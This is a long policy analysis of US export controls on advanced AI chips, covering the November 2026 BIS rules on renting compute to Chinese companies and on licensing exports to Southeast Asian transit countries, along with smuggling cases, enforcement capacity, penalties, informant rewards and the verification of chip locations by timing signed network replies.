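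The price is strangely high for an ordinary rental in Malaysia, where the rental company could buy the servers at the normal price. A smuggler's markup on servers in China would better explain it. But a rental contract can also include power, networking and support, so the price doesn't establish where the servers are. Many Chinese companies were openly renting servers abroad, and Moonshot may have done the same, but if its servers are in China, someone broke US law to get them there.

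Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* cites a CNBC report that Moonshot was also negotiating with at least one data center operator in Europe for 8,000 or more Blackwell chips, mainly to run finished models, and had asked about training. Nvidia had reportedly told its data center customers to rent no more than 49 percent of their capacity to Chinese companies.

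### What section 744.24 requires

The November rule regulates renting mainly by restricting hardware sales. It adds section 744.24 to the EAR, which requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to certain data centers anywhere outside the United States. A license is needed when the supplier has "knowledge" that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that are headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Most of those companies are Chinese.

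A chip designer, server maker, distributor or anyone else who sends the hardware to such a data center may need the license. WilmerHale notes that an operator may need one too, even if it had no part in importing the chips. The rule makes no exception for data centers that American companies run abroad, but it doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because the chips in them haven't been exported. Under this section, an American cloud company would need a license to serve ByteDance on a large scale from Johor, but not from Texas.

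"Knowledge" of a prohibited use includes awareness that it is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. It has to obtain the data center's customer checks, which should show whether people or companies in China or another D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the data center refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS can also notify a company in writing that particular shipments need a license.

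The limit covers computing power provided "to or for" Chinese companies, so it also counts capacity rented to, for example, a British company that trains models for a Chinese one. The rule's preamble, which Holland & Knight quotes, goes further and includes a customer "providing SI models to a D:5 company". Taken literally, that could cover a European software company that rents a large cluster and sells a translation model to a Chinese airline. BIS presumably didn't have such a company in mind, but a careful data center operator would still have to ask about such sales.

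An operator can't get under the limit by dividing its chips among "linked data centers", because BIS adds together sites on a common network that share resources and workloads as a single pool. Cloud companies commonly run their sites this way, so Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

The license requirement also applies after a chip is delivered. Suppose a Thai data center buys 2,000 H100s for a local bank, loses the bank's business and rents the chips to Alibaba. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license even though the chips haven't moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers that ship without a license must warn their customers about this. The EAR doesn't cover many foreign-made products that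 contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but BIS does not allow that exemption here.

Companies that need a license can't use the EAR's license exceptions, but BIS will consider each application on its merits. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still face a presumption of denial when they apply to buy chips, so BIS could approve a company's application to rent machines to ByteDance but refuse ByteDance's application to buy identical ones.

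The rule exempts computing power that customers use only for a "commercial recommender system", software that chooses which videos or products a person sees. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The exception matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose business depends on recommendations. It is hard to enforce because the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. Detecting this would require monitoring what the chips are doing, but the rule relies on reports from the companies involved.

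Data centers that were already providing a "significant" volume of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant" here, though lawyers assume it means more than 12 million TPP. Data centers that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like being denied new chips than being fined for using their current ones.

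### How much computing power the threshold allows

The limit of 12 million TPP equals only about 750 H100s, at 16,000 TPP each. The National Law Review calculates how many units of each product it takes to pass the limit, using a slightly lower figure of 15,832 TPP for the H100.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758, or 95 eight-chip servers |
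| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 (later Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |
| Cabinet of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Cabinet of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

At eight chips per server, Moonshot's 32 servers would hold 256 B300s, with a total of 13.8 million TPP. That contract alone would exceed the limit if the servers were abroad. Even with the weaker B200, the European cluster Moonshot asked about would have at least 288 million TPP, 24 times the limit.

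The amount needed to train a large model falls between those two. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, with a final run of about 2.8 million chip-hours. An H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so that cluster had about 33 million TPP, nearly three times the new limit. On 750 H100s the same run would take about five months instead of two. This understates the smaller cluster's disadvantage, because developers also need chips for the experiments that come before the final run. Meta used about 16,000 H100s, more than 20 times the limit, for its largest Llama 3.1 model, also in 2024.

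A patient Chinese developer could therefore still train something like DeepSeek V3 in a data center below the threshold, but not a model that competes with the newest American ones. The limit also appears to cover all of a data center's Chinese customers together. If so, ten start-ups that each rent 100 H100s in the same data center would together exceed the limit.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new limit. The older limit counted chips shipped to a customer, while the new one counts access that a data center provides. Still, a data center's Chinese business now needs a license at a much smaller scale than exporters had reason to expect. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, enough to power several thousand H100s.

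### Whether BIS can regulate a service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control the movement of goods, software and technology. The legally strongest part of section 744.24 stays close to that power. BIS has long refused licenses because of how a buyer intends to use a product, and this part applies the same reasoning to how a data center plans to use its chips. A supplier who objects would have to argue that renting chips to Chinese companies isn't a "use".

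The part covering chips that are already abroad is weaker. BIS says that a server's end use changes when its operator starts renting it to a Chinese company, and that this change counts as a transfer. The operator could answer that it still owns the server and still uses it to rent out computing power, and that only its customer has changed. On that view, BIS is licensing the service, which it said for years it could not do. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the result as a license requirement "based on services provided through the use of items".

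The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) itself seemed to doubt that it had this authority. WilmerHale point out that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed Congress would have to change the law first. The November rule may not have been BIS's idea, either. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), calls the rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually mention that somebody else wrote their rule, and WilmerHale take this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it.

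The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate has not passed it, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The bill would amend the 2018 law so that BIS could regulate foreign people's remote access to controlled items, including over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS could then require a license for the rental itself, without having to argue that a server had been transferred when it had not moved.

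The act might also close the gap for data centers inside the United States. Chips in Texas, for example, are already subject to the EAR, so a power to control remote access to such items could extend to a Chinese company renting them. The AI Overwatch Act also has terms on renting chips, and if Congress passes those terms in the defense bill, part of the argument about authority would no longer matter.

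Without a new law, the question may not reach a judge for some time, because Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary court review of agency rules. A court will most likely consider it only if BIS penalizes an operator and the operator argues in its defense that BIS had no power to require a license.

### Whether renting was already restricted

BIS also claims that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. It says in the preamble that the older control on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China has "never been limited" to shipments that such an entity receives. In its view, the control also applies when a Chinese company is the buyer behind the transaction or remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS advises companies that have violated the requirement under this interpretation to report themselves.

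BIS has a reasonable argument about the most extreme cases, because "for" is a broader word than "to". If an operator buys 10,000 chips because ByteDance has agreed to rent all of them for five years, it is fair to say the operator bought them for ByteDance. It would be odd if a company could avoid the 2023 rule completely by having another company buy the chips and rent them to it.

The 50 percent test is much harder to find in those words, because an exporter could not tell from "for an entity" that a data center with 49 percent Chinese use is lawful and one with 51 percent is not. BIS's conduct also counts against the test. In May 2025 it called training models for Chinese companies a red flag, which would have been a strange description of something that was often already forbidden. Wise wrote in January 2026 that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. It is also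 awkward that BIS supported a bill to gain a power it says it has been using since 2023.

Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past data centers "contestable", and National Law Review openly mocks them. Both write for companies that may have to defend themselves, so they have a reason to be skeptical, but they seem right on this point. An exporter in 2024 who read the rule, the 2009 advice and the 2014 advice would have concluded that renting was lawful. A judge asked to approve a penalty would want to know how the exporter could have known otherwise.

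Nvidia's reported advice to keep Chinese customers to 49 percent of capacity complicates this a little. The figure is just below BIS's threshold, which suggests that Nvidia knew or guessed the bureau's interpretation before the rule came out. It doesn't show when Nvidia reached that view, or whether smaller companies had any chance to do the same.

BIS's claim could affect a lot of business. Chinese companies lease about 65 percent of Johor's data center capacity, so they very likely lease more than half of some sites there. Suppliers to those sites can either report themselves, which means accepting BIS's reading, or stay silent and risk a court upholding it. BIS may be less interested in collecting fines than in making suppliers nervous enough to drop data centers that mostly serve Chinese companies, and the claim can do that without being tested in court.

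### What the control can see

Section 744.24 depends on data centers knowing who their customers are. The smuggling cases involved buyers who lied about the end user, and a tenant can do the same. A Chinese developer could rent through a Singapore company with a local director and an owner registered somewhere that keeps ownership records secret. BIS expected this and told operators to check for indirect control so that companies couldn't avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". An honest operator can trace ownership through one or two companies, but most compliance departments won't be able to trace it through a well-made chain of them.

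A company that rents out chips has more chances than a server maker to notice who its customer really is. A tenant needs the machines for months, pays every month, and calls when something breaks, so the operator could notice, for example, that a small Singapore firm's engineers all work in Beijing. A server maker may deal with a smuggler only once. But the operator may not report what it notices, because it would lose the rent.

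A Chinese company could also get around the limit by splitting its work among providers. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, none of them would pass 12 million TPP. This arrangement would be much worse for training than 7,000 chips in one place, because chips that train a model together must exchange results constantly, and connections between distant cities are far slower than the cables inside a building. If the company joined the sites into one system, BIS could argue that they had become linked data centers. Running a finished model is easier to divide, since each site can hold its own copy and answer its own users. The limit therefore restricts training more than use, and Moonshot was mainly looking for chips to run its models.

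Small operators can still fall under the older control, which BIS now reads as having no minimum size. An operator that rents all of its 500 H100s to Moonshot is below the new threshold but above the older control's 50 percent limit. To satisfy both tests, an operator must keep its Chinese business under 750 H100s and under half of its capacity. Splitting rentals among such operators can supply a determined laboratory, but replacing the roughly one million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China rents would take almost 1,400 unconnected data centers.

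BIS has the least influence over operators with no American owners, customers or staff. Nearly all advanced chips remain subject to US rules wherever they are, but American inspectors can't enter a data center in Johor without local cooperation, and a Malaysian company that serves only Chinese tenants may not care much about an American fine. It may care more about being able to buy new chips, because Nvidia's are far more efficient than the old ones and an operator that can't get them will struggle to keep customers. The threat of losing access works best on companies that plan to grow. A company that has already bought its chips and signed a five-year lease with a Chinese developer could ignore the February deadline and collect rent until the lease ends.

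## Licenses for transit countries and the capacity to enforce them

A Malaysian data center that wants new Nvidia chips now needs American permission even if it has no Chinese customers. The second part of the November 2026 rule requires a license to send an advanced AI chip, or a server containing one, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer one to a new user or use inside those countries. This requirement has no minimum, whereas the control on rented computing power, section 744.24, applies only above 12 million TPP.

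Until November, a front company in Southeast Asia had to deceive only the seller to get AI chips. "Company-1" in the Super Micro case seems to have bought $2.5 billion worth of servers without needing BIS to approve any of the sales. A license application gives BIS the buyer's name before the chips are exported.

### How the five-country license works

BIS chose the five countries because it sees "an unacceptable risk of diversion" there. The commerce secretary can add more after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Exports to more than 40 countries already needed licenses under the 2023 rule. Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*, a Bloomberg story from July 2025, described a draft covering Malaysia and Thailand, and a rule appeared 16 months later.

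Exporters that file monthly reports with BIS don't need a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, according to A&O Shearman. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a similar condition to Congress in 2025, saying that allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data centre operator".

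The exemption is based on the assumption that American owners are less likely to divert chips. That is probably true of Microsoft, but Alan Hao Hsu, who pleaded guilty in the Texas case, ran his smuggling through a company in Houston. A smuggler could also quickly set up an American parent for a Malaysian company. The monthly reports would at least give BIS names to check, if its staff have time.

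The license requirement took effect on November 19, and goods already in transit had 30 days to arrive. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get a license, but that period applies to data centers already renting to Chinese companies. BIS skipped the usual advance notice, citing its powers under the 2018 export control law. It had good reason to, since the alleged smugglers in the Super Micro case moved $510 million of servers in the weeks before an earlier deadline. However, smugglers in Malaysia and Thailand had been able to read about the new requirement since July 2025.

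It is less clear how BIS will decide the applications. A&O Shearman lists a presumption of approval for the United Arab Emirates and a presumption of denial for China, but no standard for the five new countries.

BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It says it will watch for them and may respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower standing in the American export control system. It may also put the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List. Import restrictions would hurt Malaysia badly, because record exports, driven by demand for AI-related products, helped its economy grow by 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Which countries are at risk depends on what counts as tolerating evasion. Malaysia's trade minister admits that the government doesn't know who imports the chips, so it may have unintentionally tolerated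 a good deal of evasion.

### Chips made for a hidden customer

China can also get advanced chips without smuggling finished ones, if a foreign foundry unknowingly makes a Chinese company's design. This has happened at TSMC. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, told the foundry what it had found, and TSMC reported the violation to the US authorities. By then millions of chips had gone to China, according to Lawfare. Some of TSMC's silicon ended up in Huawei's Ascend accelerators. By ChinaTalk's count, these accelerators have given China more computing power than smuggling had through 2025, although not all their silicon came from TSMC.

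A foundry in this position can truthfully say it didn't know. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore left it to foundries and packagers to overcome a presumption that certain advanced chips need a license. They can overcome it if BIS has approved the chip's designer or if the designer counts as "authorized", which depends partly on where it is headquartered. In other cases, it depends on who packages the chip and how many transistors it has.

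The November 2026 rule closes some of these routes. According to Morrison Foerster, the ones that remain depend on where the designer is and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS says the change affects designers in places that need a license for AI chips, which now include the five new countries. A Chinese company that opens a design office in Singapore to order from TSMC will therefore find it harder to pass as an ordinary customer.

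These restrictions also burden honest chip designers. Those based outside Taiwan and two groups of countries that the United States trusts can no longer be "authorized", and Holland & Knight points out that this excludes Israel. An Israeli designer that BIS has not already approved faces immediate disruption, although none of the main diversion cases is known to involve one.

The presumption is probably the better designed of the two controls, because only a few foundries can make these chips and they have a lot to lose. TSMC reported its own violation, but a server reseller in Jakarta has much less reason to do so.

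### Whether the trade moves elsewhere

When only exports to certain countries need a license, smugglers have a reason to ship through others. The 2023 rule extended licensing to parts of the Middle East and elsewhere but not to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand, and most of the alleged smuggling later ran through those four countries. This is consistent with smugglers changing routes to avoid the rule, but they might have chosen Southeast Asia anyway because it is close to China and has many new data centers.

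The figures people usually cite are weak evidence of displacement. Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 8.5 percent in fiscal 2024 to 18.14 percent in fiscal 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*. The rise came soon after Washington tightened the rules on sales to China, but the figures are based on where Nvidia sent its bills, rather than where the chips went. The same problem affects the $104 billion that Nvidia booked through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72 percent from the year before, which includes some revenue from Taiwan and China.

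Shipping data are better evidence of where chips go than billing data. By mid-2025 Malaysia had become a major destination for computing equipment from Taiwan, according to Shilov's *US reportedly plans to curb sales of AI GPUs*. Singapore had arrested nine people over server sales that February, so some buyers may have moved to Malaysia. But Microsoft, ByteDance and others had also put more than $25 billion into the Malaysian state of Johor in the previous year and a half, and data centers there need servers. Trade totals can't separate this legitimate demand from diversion.

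The criminal defendants in Taiwan allegedly sent servers through Indonesia, where exports now need a license, but also through Japan and directly to China. Washington is unlikely to add Japan to a list of diversion risks. C4ADS also found shipments that had passed through India, which isn't among the five countries the rule covers. Smugglers therefore have other routes, and some were using them before the rule.

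Moving to another country would make smuggling harder, however. A smuggler needs a front company, a bank, a freight firm and a salesperson who believes the cover story. That story is much easier to believe in Johor, where dozens of unfamiliar companies are building data centers, than in a country where an order for 500 Blackwell servers would be the largest anyone had seen. If the licenses push smuggling out of Southeast Asia, it will probably shrink and become more expensive.

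Chip rental may move to other countries more easily. Section 744.24 applies everywhere, but a Chinese developer that stays below the section's limit can now find operators that are outside the five countries and get new chips without a license. Moonshot was already looking at data centers in Europe in 2026.

### How Malaysia and Nvidia responded

Malaysia has promised to monitor these chips before. In March 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, formed a task force after the US government asked him to ensure that servers reached their intended destinations. His successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, wants the US government's list of importers so that customs officers can create a register. Until the register exists, Malaysia's export permits are of limited use, because nobody recorded the chips' arrival.

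The government has now pledged to tell data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve companies that the United States has blacklisted, according to The Straits Times. It is also checking with customs whether any imported chips have since left the country. The new licenses could also solve Johari's problem. Buyers will have to identify themselves to BIS, and exporters will report exempt sales every month, so Washington will have most of the list he wants. But BIS may not share it quickly, since Singapore has complained that it got little American help with Megaspeed.

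Nvidia went further than the rule required, telling Dell, Super Micro and other partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to three people cited in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story from late November. They didn't know whether the halt was temporary. It is also unclear whether the halt covers American-owned data centers, which don't need a license. Nvidia declined to comment. Its caution is understandable, since Congress was about to question its chief executive and an unlicensed sale would have been very damaging.

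YTL Power, whose data center business is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value in the week the Megaspeed affair broke, before the rule was published. After the rule came out, some banks stopped providing about $500 million of credit to Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to rent chips to ByteDance. A cloud executive told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply for a license and that the result was "sheer chaos in the region".

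The halt is a poor test of the license requirement because, for now, it stops smugglers and honest buyers alike. The requirement will be tested when shipments resume and BIS has to distinguish between them.

### Investigators and inspections

BIS has a small staff for this job, with fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Atlantic and CBS News. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees had left the Commerce Department in 18 months. BIS also assigned agents to guard Lutnick, usually three or four at a time, which is a small share of all its agents but equal to about a third of the number posted overseas. Commerce confirmed the temporary assignments and cited threats against him. The department's inspector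 general began a review of how BIS oversees advanced chips on November 20.

Export control officers, who work from American embassies and consulates and visit buyers, matter most for the transit countries. BIS has 25 of them, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, a figure that presumably includes staff who aren't special agents. In fiscal year 2025, BIS made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, and the officers did about 88 percent of them, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. That is roughly 65 checks per officer, or a little more than one a week. The checks cover everything BIS controls, including machine tools and aircraft parts as well as chips.

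BIS made only 54 of those checks before deciding on a license. The other 1,786 came after shipment, when a smuggler may already have moved the goods or replaced them with dummies. The five-country rule depends on pre-license checks. Even if American companies own half of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects, visiting each of the others once would take more pre-license checks than BIS made worldwide that year.

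In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million from BIS, about a tenth of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. The administration has since asked Congress for $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, an increase of 91.5 percent. The plan would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, add 290 agents and increase the number of officers abroad to more than 65. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle.

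The request doesn't mention the backlog of license applications. BIS reportedly put some licenses on hold in 2025 and told its staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. The new rule will add applications from five countries to the backlog. If BIS reviews them slowly, honest operators will wait for months with empty buildings, but if it hurries, it will approve companies it hasn't looked at.

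New staff also won't help if the government doesn't want to act, and that reluctance may be why it added nothing to the Entity List for more than a year.

### What the penalties consist of

BIS says penalties for export violations rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents bring in three to ten times their cost in fines each year. The 2025 total was 2.7 times the current enforcement budget, just below his range, but the 2024 total was only about an eighth of that budget.

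A few settlements make up most of the civil penalties. BIS imposed $108 million in fiscal 2025, including $95 million on Cadence, an American maker of chip design software. It imposed $258 million in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026. If that total includes the $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, all other penalties in the period came to about $6 million. Neither the Cadence case nor the Applied Materials case concerned AI accelerators.

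BIS also reported 65 criminal convictions, 232 seizures and 455 warning letters in fiscal 2025, so it does more than settle with large companies. But the growth in penalties is poor evidence that smugglers face a greater risk of punishment, because it comes mostly from cases against well-known companies that have lawyers, records and money, unlike a shell company in Kuala Lumpur.

### A license for an empty office

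BIS has already tried vetting buyers of AI chips one by one, when approving H200 sales to China. Commerce had cleared about ten buyers by May 2026 (Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026) and later around two dozen (Tom's Hardware, *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*).

One went to a company called New Matrix. At its listed address in a Beijing industrial park, New York Times reporters found an unfinished room with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company wasn't in the building's directory, and the property managers had no record of it. According to the original report, carried by The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), New Matrix was 17 months old and its website named no staff. Two of its main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the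 United States put on the Entity List in 2024. Analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with Wise Road.

New Matrix moved to the empty room only this fall, after Commerce had approved the company, so the room is less of a failure in the review than it seems. At the time of approval, New Matrix's registered address was a compound that thousands of other companies also use for their paperwork. A reviewer could have found that out in a few minutes, and it should have been just as worrying as an empty room.

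Commerce approved New Matrix to assemble H200s into servers for someone else, though some headlines describe it as a buyer. Commerce also approved Maginfra to do this, another new company with a deserted office and apparent ties to the blacklisted server maker Inspur. The assembly role makes the approvals harder to defend, since an assembler passes the chips on. The January 2026 rule requires Chinese buyers to screen their own customers, which would be difficult for a company with no visible employees.

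Nobody has shown that either company diverted a chip, and few H200s have been delivered to China. The government had also decided that it wanted these sales, so reviewers may have felt little pressure to refuse. Still, if BIS can miss this in two dozen applications, it is hard to be confident that it would catch similar problems in hundreds from Southeast Asia, where front companies will look more legitimate.

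### Rewards for informants

Outsiders have exposed some of the most important cases. Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip, and TechInsights found the TSMC chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, sponsored by Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would pay people for such information. An informant whose original evidence led to a fine would get 10 to 30 percent of what the government collected, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from Rounds's office. BIS would also have to set up a secure reporting site and protect informants from retaliation, and fines would pay for the program.

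The bill is modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's rewards for reporting financial fraud. Those rewards have helped bring in more than $6 billion in penalties, according to the *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports the bill. Informants on export violations already have some options, including a Justice Department pilot program described in National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, but BIS runs none of them.

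The Senate took up an amended version of the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act on May 20, 2026, and passed it unanimously (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill was waiting in the House in June, according to Whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) listed three chip bills in the Senate's defense bill, and this one was not among them. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless the House acts or Congress adds it to another law.

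The reward would work best on employees of large companies, because it is a share of the money collected. If BIS collected an $80 million fine from a server maker, the informant would get between $8 million and $24 million, far more than a sales commission. A warehouse worker who reported a shell company with no money would get nothing. Investigators would also have to follow up on the tips, and Kessler says his already have too many. The bill would therefore do more good if BIS also got the new agents.

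### What a smuggler can expect to lose

A rough calculation shows where enforcement deters smuggling and where it doesn't. Suppose a broker buys $40 million worth of servers, about the value of the 74 that reached China in the Taiwan case. Suppose also that he has a 25 percent chance of being caught, Epoch AI's median guess for the share of smuggling that investigators detect. The maximum civil fine under the Export Control Reform Act for a deal this large is twice its value, or $80 million.

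The table assumes a profit after costs of either 30 or 100 percent of the purchase price, because no one outside the trade knows the usual profit. The higher figure is plausible, given that Moonshot's rental contracts valued B300 servers at nearly four times their price in Taiwan. Each figure in the table is the broker's average result, including the three times in four that he gets away with it.

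| If the authorities catch him | 30 percent profit | 100 percent profit |
|---|---|---|
| They seize the servers and collect the fine | loses $21 million | breaks even |
| The servers have gone, but they collect the fine | loses $8 million | gains $20 million |
| They seize the servers but can't collect a fine | loses $1 million | gains $20 million |
| The servers have gone and they can't collect a fine | gains $12 million | gains $40 million |

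In the first row, for example, the broker makes $12 million three times in four, which is worth $9 million on average. One time in four he loses the $40 million servers and pays $80 million, which costs him $30 million on average. Overall, he loses an average of $21 million.

The law as written deters him at the lower profit, but a broker who uses a shell company and delivers quickly is in the last row, where he loses nothing if caught. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that pending bills could raise fines further, but a larger fine makes no difference to someone who won't pay the current one.

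The result is different for an established seller. If a server maker earned a 10 percent margin on $510 million of servers, it would make $51 million and risk a fine of $1.02 billion. Knowingly selling to smugglers would stop being worthwhile once the chance of paying that fine passed 5 percent. This is a good argument for rules that require sellers and foundries to find out who their customers are, although BIS would still have to prove a violation.

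The calculation leaves out prison, which should matter more than money to anyone the courts can reach. Wally Liaw, Super Micro's co-founder, faces up to 20 years on the main charge. If the allegations are true, he must have thought he was very unlikely to get caught, because otherwise no plausible profit would have been worth the risk. A broker in China who never travels may not have to worry about prison.

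Seizures would deter the people whom fines can't reach. If smugglers make a 30 percent profit, seizing a little under one shipment in four would make smuggling unprofitable even without fines. Inspectors would have to reach the servers before they leave for China, but most of BIS's checks come after the chips have shipped.

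## Finding out where a chip is after it is sold

If officials in Washington could check a chip's location remotely, they could do so every day and send an inspector only when the result looked wrong. Modern AI chips already contain most of the technology for this. The harder questions are what a result proves and who has to act when a chip doesn't respond.

### Timing a reply

Satellite positioning, which phones use, is poorly suited to locating chips because its signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls and easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that the most promising approach is to time a chip's reply over a network. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

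The test needs a computer at a place that officials know, called a landmark server. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in its hardware, then sends the signature back. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the exchange took. The signal had to reach the chip and return in that time, so

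maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fiber travels about 200,000 km a second. If a server receives the chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal traveled at most 1,000 km round trip, so the chip is no more than 500 km from the server.

The chip signs each answer with its key so that an ordinary computer next to the server can't answer for a chip in Shenzhen. That computer would have to forward the question to Shenzhen and wait for the signed answer, and the server would detect the delay. The server sends a new number each time, so the chip can't sign its answers in advance.

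Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a cautious official would assume the higher speed.

| Round-trip time | Farthest the chip can be, by fiber | Farthest the chip can be, at the speed of light in air |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 50 milliseconds | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |

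Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, just across the border. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal needs about 13 milliseconds to get there and back, so a reply within 5 milliseconds rules out Hainan.

An owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip look farther away, so a slow reply proves very little. But the owner can't speed the reply up past the physical limit on signal speed, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as nobody has extracted the chip's key.

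Even a chip that is where it should be will often reply slowly, because cables rarely run straight, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Every extra millisecond adds at least 100 km to the radius of the area that the server can't rule out. If a chip 10 km from the Singapore server takes 20 milliseconds to reply, a reply that slow could also have come from Hainan. The usual remedy is to query the chip many times and keep the fastest reply, because congestion can only add time. Putting landmark servers close to data centers also helps. IAPS estimates, as cited by Transformer, that this would take 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or at most $12.5 million a year.

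Nearby borders are a bigger problem than slow networks. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China and about 320 km from the Chinese city of Nanning. A chip in either city could answer a server in Hanoi within 5 milliseconds. To rule out a move across the border, officials would need a reply in under a millisecond, which in practice requires a server in the same city and a very good connection.

Even a perfect result shows only that the chip was nearby at that moment. Someone could move it the next day, so officials have to repeat the test. The result also doesn't show who owns the chip or who is using it over the internet from another country.

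A chip that is switched off, disconnected or still in its box can't respond to a location check. Smuggled chips would often be in one of these states, but so would chips in servers awaiting installation or in machines that a bank deliberately keeps offline. Patterns would therefore be more useful than single failures. If 500 chips sold to one customer in Jakarta all stop responding in the same week, someone should visit. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly argues that imperfect checks could give BIS an early signal and help it target inspections better.

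### Software reports and physical counts

A data center can also report its chips' locations through ordinary monitoring software. The software is cheap and runs constantly, but it relies on data from the operator's own machines. It suits an honest operator who wants to prove that no chips are missing, but officials also need the chip's signature and a timed reply to catch a dishonest one.

A person counting servers can find machines that are switched off or still in boxes. Dummy servers can fool an inspector who only reads labels, as the conspirators in the Super Micro case allegedly intended, but they can't sign a random number. An inspector could therefore pick a few servers, have them switched on and check that each one can sign a random number.

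A seller's count of its chips may also cover only those that have been deployed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Huang this fall called Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed "completely normal" and said, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one." (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) Yet tens of thousands of Megaspeed's processors were unaccounted for, by Epoch AI's figures, and Megaspeed hadn't wanted Nvidia to look in every box. Huang's statement may have been literally true, since chips in sealed boxes have not been deployed.

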